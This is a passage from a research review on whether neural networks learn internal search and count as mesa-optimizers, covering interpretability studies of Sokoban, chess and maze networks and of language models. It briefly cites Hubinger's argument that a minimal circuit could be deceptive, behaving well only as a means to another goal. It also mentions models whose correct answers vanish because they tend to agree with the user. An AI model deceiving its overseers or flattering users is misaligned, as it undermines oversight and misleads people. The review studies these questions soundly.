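Vendrov and Wentworth meant partly different things by "search". Vendrov meant evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and so did not consider most human problem-solving very search-like. Vendrov thought Wentworth's definition was too broad because it included methods that calculate the best answer directly. Another commenter thought it might even include lookup tables, but Wentworth replied that it excluded methods specific to a small number of problems. Under Vendrov's definition, a network that worked through constraints might not be searching, but it could still plan for the wrong goal.

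The disagreement over compactness was more substantial. Vendrov thought that training finds solutions with small weights, not short descriptions. If large networks contained short programs, Vendrov argued, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred, but performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network's unused degrees of freedom might be spread across combinations of weights, so deleting individual weights would not remove them. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that demonstrating this would matter a great deal.

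Beren Millidge described the same trade-off in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimization works out each answer from scratch, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. Amortized optimization learns a function from examples of problems and solutions, then applies it to new problems. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little. A direct optimizer can play chess well with only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized one would need to train on millions of games. Many strong systems combine the two, including the Go program AlphaGo, which uses learned functions to guide an explicit search.

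Ordinary neural-network training is amortized, so Millidge asks whether it can produce a direct optimizer inside the learned function. This matters for safety because an amortized system's behaviour should stay fairly close to its training examples, while a direct optimizer with enough computation can arrive at something very different. Millidge is uncertain, but thinks the design of current networks makes powerful internal search difficult.

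NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, explain how the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, weakens the case that training favours search. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing each token (a word or part of a word). The layers also do not share weights, so if a search evaluates positions at several stages, training must build a separate evaluator for each one. This removes much of the advantage that was supposed to favour search. The lack of shared weights also makes it harder to apply one procedure to successively smaller problems.

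These limits rule out long searches but not short ones, and a single layer can process many options in parallel. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a transformer might form a rough answer in early layers, use it to identify constraints, and revise the answer in later layers. Millidge also points out that a search could extend over many passes through the network, because each token a language model writes becomes input for the next pass. Models now routinely write long chains of reasoning before answering, so the number of layers no longer limits the whole computation. But a search in the written reasoning would not show that the model also searches within a single pass.

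### When a network would search instead of remembering

A commenter asked Vendrov how the argument fitted with Hubinger's work on minimal circuits, the smallest circuits that can perform a given task. Hubinger had argued that if search is the most efficient way to do some task, then one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, meaning it behaves well only as a means to another goal. Vendrov replied that search is usually not the most efficient way to do modern tasks. Hubinger was also asking whether limiting computation could rule out deception in every case, whereas Vendrov was concerned with the typical case.

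Whether a small circuit should search for answers or store them depends on how many problems it will face. For a single maze, it can store the route. But a five-by-five grid has 40 places for an internal wall, which allows more than a trillion layouts, too many for a small circuit to store. A search that spreads outward from the start, one square at a time, reaches every accessible square within 24 steps. But if the mazes nearly always left a path open along the edge, following the edge would be simpler than searching or storing routes and would seldom fail.

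Vendrov accepted from the start that randomized mazes without such shortcuts might favour search, because little or nothing else would take less computation. After reading Wentworth's reply, Vendrov also agreed that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A* in trained networks. Vendrov thought the point about breaking problems into smaller ones was also a reason to expect this, but only in recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly.

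Vendrov made a further exception for training methods that force a compact description. The human genome is too small to list everything a person should do, so human evolution was under pressure to produce compact general procedures. That pressure may be absent for a network with billions of weights, but a future training method that restricted how much information could reach the weights might restore it.

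Both sides therefore think search is most likely when problems vary too much to memorise, shortcuts are scarce, and the network can run enough steps in sequence, preferably reusing the same weights. Mazes and board games come closest to meeting the first two conditions, and NicholasKees and janus proposed training transformers on them to see what kind of search, if any, the transformers learned.

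## What has been found inside trained networks

Wentworth asked how one would recognise a map or a search running on it. Researchers have since looked for both inside networks trained on games and puzzles, where they know in advance what a map of the board or a good plan would contain. They describe what they found as plans, look-ahead or search, so applying Wentworth's terms to it is an interpretation.

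### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

The most detailed results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

The network uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one move to the next, and it runs three layers three times before each move. It has 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model. In training it gets 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Nobody gives it a model of the game or a search procedure.

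Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one of these networks and looked for its plans with probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a given piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Although each probe used the activity at just one square, the probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

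The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a direct but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer, workable route replaced it.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added patterns to the network's activity. Along the short route, they added the pattern that the probes associated with "never". They also added the pattern associated with the first turn onto the long route. In the last layer, these edits made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts, respectively.

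### Walking in circles to think

Near the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, argued that it does this to gain computing time. When they showed the network the opening position six extra times before letting it move, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared, and it solved 4.7 percent more levels. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agent stood still, while the total number of steps spent in cycles stayed about the same.

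The plan also grew faster while the agent circled, by about 2.0 squares per step compared with 1.4 at similar points in other games, and its accuracy rose faster too. The extra time mattered most in levels where the obvious first push was a mistake. Without that time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early and blocked the rest of the solution.

In Wentworth's terms, the agent acts in the territory to get more time to use its map. But the walking is not search-in-territory, because the agent already sees the whole board and learns nothing from the squares it crosses.

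A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about this work from the research group FAR AI, asked how anyone knew that the network used the extra time to search. It might instead be extracting more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network would. The pacing fits either explanation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues themselves concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had tried and failed to find a value for each plan. The levels that needed more thinking time also did not match those on which the A* route-finding algorithm has to examine more positions.

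### Why a probe can mislead

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. An engine's noise reveals a car's speed, but muffling the engine does not slow the car down. To test for use, an experimenter has to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for several probes:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended, on average (%) | The same, counting any workable alternative (%) |
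|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, yet editing what it reads hardly affects the agent. This may be because the information is a by-product of the plan for the boxes. A probe can work out the next box from the whole plan, even if the network never uses that information. A probe may also compute part of the answer itself, which is why Bush and colleagues compared theirs with probes given only the board.

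A failed edit also doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. The edits in the table changed only one square of the plan, so the network received contradictory information. Stronger edits can disrupt the network so badly that it acts at random. Later work on the same network found a better way to edit the agent's route, which raised the success rate from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. The remaining edits failed because the network uses that route only when the agent is not pushing a box.

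### How the network builds its plan

That later work, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced much of the algorithm in the network's weights instead of relying on probes. It appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid laid out like the board. In 59 of them, which the authors call path channels, activity on a square represents a future move from that square. For example, a strong signal in a "down" channel means a box there will move down. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others extend to about fifty, so the network can store two different moves for a square that two boxes will cross at different times.

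To test the labels, the authors erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

The plan starts as short segments leading forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network then extends each segment to the next square using small sets of weights called kernels, which it applies identically at every square. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to continue in a line until something stops it. Walls and targets send negative signals that keep the path from running through them. The kernels therefore contain some of the rules of the game, and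 the authors compare them to the transition model in an ordinary planning program, which predicts the result of each move.

When a planned path hits a dead end, the negative signal from the wall spreads back along it. In one level, a path growing from a target went straight through a junction, turned and ran into a wall. The signal travelled back to the junction and weakened that branch until the other direction took over. When researchers forced the signal at the wall to be positive, the network drew its plan through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, this intervention stopped the path from retreating 85.1 percent of the time when applied in the long-range channels and 48.9 percent in the short-range ones.

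If two routes remain open, the short-range channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes part, until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon faded. Removing the connections between the two directions kept both active.

This explains much of the pacing. The extra time lets paths spread, retreat and compete, which feature extraction alone would not explain. The researchers also used this account to fix a failure. The network could solve the dead-end level on a 20-by-20 grid but not on larger ones, because its signals faded over long distances. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve versions up to 40 by 40.

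The researchers could not label 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. A small change in an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar main parts, so these parts are not an accident of one training run.

### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

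Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but say they can identify only "sort of a value function".

The network clearly has a map, and it compares options on that map. It plans for each box separately and compares partial routes wherever they meet, without ever listing and scoring complete plans. This counts as search in Wentworth's broad sense, though it might not for someone who reserves the word for generating and ranking whole candidates.

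The network's objective is difficult to identify. The authors use the term "value function" for the strength of the signals in the path channels, the same signals that represent the plan. Strong paths survive and weak ones disappear. But this strength does not measure what the training rewarded. Each step reduces the score, so a good value function would favour short routes, and the authors found no record of a route's length in these signals.

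They demonstrated this with a level that had a route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each, it chose the longer one, whose signal arrived more strongly. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. The search never measures length. The agent normally takes short routes, but only because plans spread one square at a time and a short path usually connects first.

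Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on the definition. It fits the slides' definition, an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. It fits the 2019 definition less well, because that also requires an explicitly represented objective. The network represents where the targets are, and its paths grow towards them, so anyone reading its state can identify its goal. But no separate part ranks the plans, and the network does not represent its preference for short routes at all. It is best described as a system that searches a map and partly represents its objective.

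This affects whether someone could find a network's goal and replace it. They could perhaps redirect the boxes by changing where the network registers a target. But the network has no stored preference for speed that they could edit, and changing how the paths spread would also change the search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with an ordinary search program, which explores them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead by itself when the search program is removed. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights and a separate set of activations for each square of the board.

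They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each, they made a slightly altered board on which the right move was no longer best, then copied the network's activity on the altered board into its processing of the original, one square at a time. Copying the activity for a square that matters to the decision should make the network less likely to find the right move.

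As expected, the square where the player's next move would land mattered, but so did the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Changing the activity on that later square in one middle layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect among unrelated squares was much smaller. A probe could also identify the later move with 92 percent accuracy.

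This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. It does not show that the network compares several futures, because each puzzle had a single winning line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) therefore studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two moves. Disrupting the square for the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it weighed the moves partly by what they led to. Cruz also found weaker traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

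Any network that gives a probability to every legal move compares options in a weak sense, but whether it compares their consequences matters more. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the processing behind each candidate move in another Leela network and found largely separate pathways running in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network assigned that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to one pawn's defensive role.

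The network can also find the right move and then discard it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have played the solution at a middle layer but did not choose it in the final output. When they repeated Jenner's experiments on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to replace them with quiet, safe moves. Shifting the network's activity to make it less cautious about the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

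The objective is hard to locate here too. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97 percent of these puzzles it rates the position after the discarded move above the position after the chosen one. So the network has something like an objective, but its choice of move does not reliably follow it. Training does not explain this in any simple way, because the network learns to imitate the results of the search program, and on these puzzles the program would have put 93.1 percent of its weight on the right move. Sandmann and colleagues think a habit of caution that works well in ordinary games carries over to positions where it doesn't.

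In the debate about mesa-optimizers, this result supports Barnett's view that a system can go wrong for reasons unrelated to an internal search. Someone who examined only the look-ahead would find it working and would predict the wrong move.

### Mazes and regression

A learned optimizer may be quite simple. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes early work at FAR AI that led to the Sokoban project. The network had learned to block off dead ends until only the path between two chosen points remained, which works because the mazes had no loops. It works on a map and can connect any two points, and the post calls it "technically a learned optimizer". But it eliminates squares without comparing routes, and joining two points is the only kind of goal it can pursue.

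Other maze studies established less. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Michael Ivanitskiy and colleagues, found a map of the maze inside transformers. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such studies identify what a network represents but not the algorithm that uses it.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimization" in a different sense. They argued that when a transformer receives a series of paired numbers and has to predict the next one, it fits a line to the examples as it processes them, reducing the error of the fit while its weights stay fixed. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "hardly agentic". It is optimization inside a trained network, but fitting a line involves no plan of action, and the best line can be calculated directly without trying alternatives.

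### Language models

Language models can search in at least three places: inside the calculation that produces one token, in the reasoning they write before answering, and in the world through tools. Only the first raises the same difficulty as the Sokoban and chess networks.

The evidence from language models is mostly about look-ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model writing poetry represents words it has not yet reached. This would help with rhyme, because it is easier to write a line towards a final word than to reach the end and then look for one that fits. A representation of the coming word is a small map of the text ahead. To show search-in-map, an experiment would also have to find that the model represents several possible endings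 and chooses between them by how well they work. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the study's explanations apply only to the prompts it examined, whereas an account of a network's weights applies to every input.

Language models can also override their own answers. Sandmann and colleagues mention studies in which the right answer was readable in a model's middle layers but disappeared by the final layer, because the prompt contained false examples or the model tended to agree with the user.

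Written reasoning is easier to inspect. When a model writes down three approaches to a problem, works out where each leads and picks one, it is searching a map that anyone can read. But the text, like a probe's reading, may not be what determines the answer. Testing this requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

Tools let a model search in the territory. A coding agent that writes three versions of a program, runs them all and keeps the fastest is comparing the programs themselves, much as the person with the balance compares rocks. If it predicts which will be fastest without running any, it is using a map. When an agent does both, a log of its actions shows which trials it ran, but not what happened inside the model between them.

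Training may connect these kinds of search. Leela's network learned to imitate an external search program and acquired some look-ahead of its own. Sandmann and colleagues note a parallel in reasoning models, where training reinforces the chains of written reasoning that reach correct answers. This might teach a model to do some of the same searching without writing it down, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether today's AI agents internally optimize a goal.
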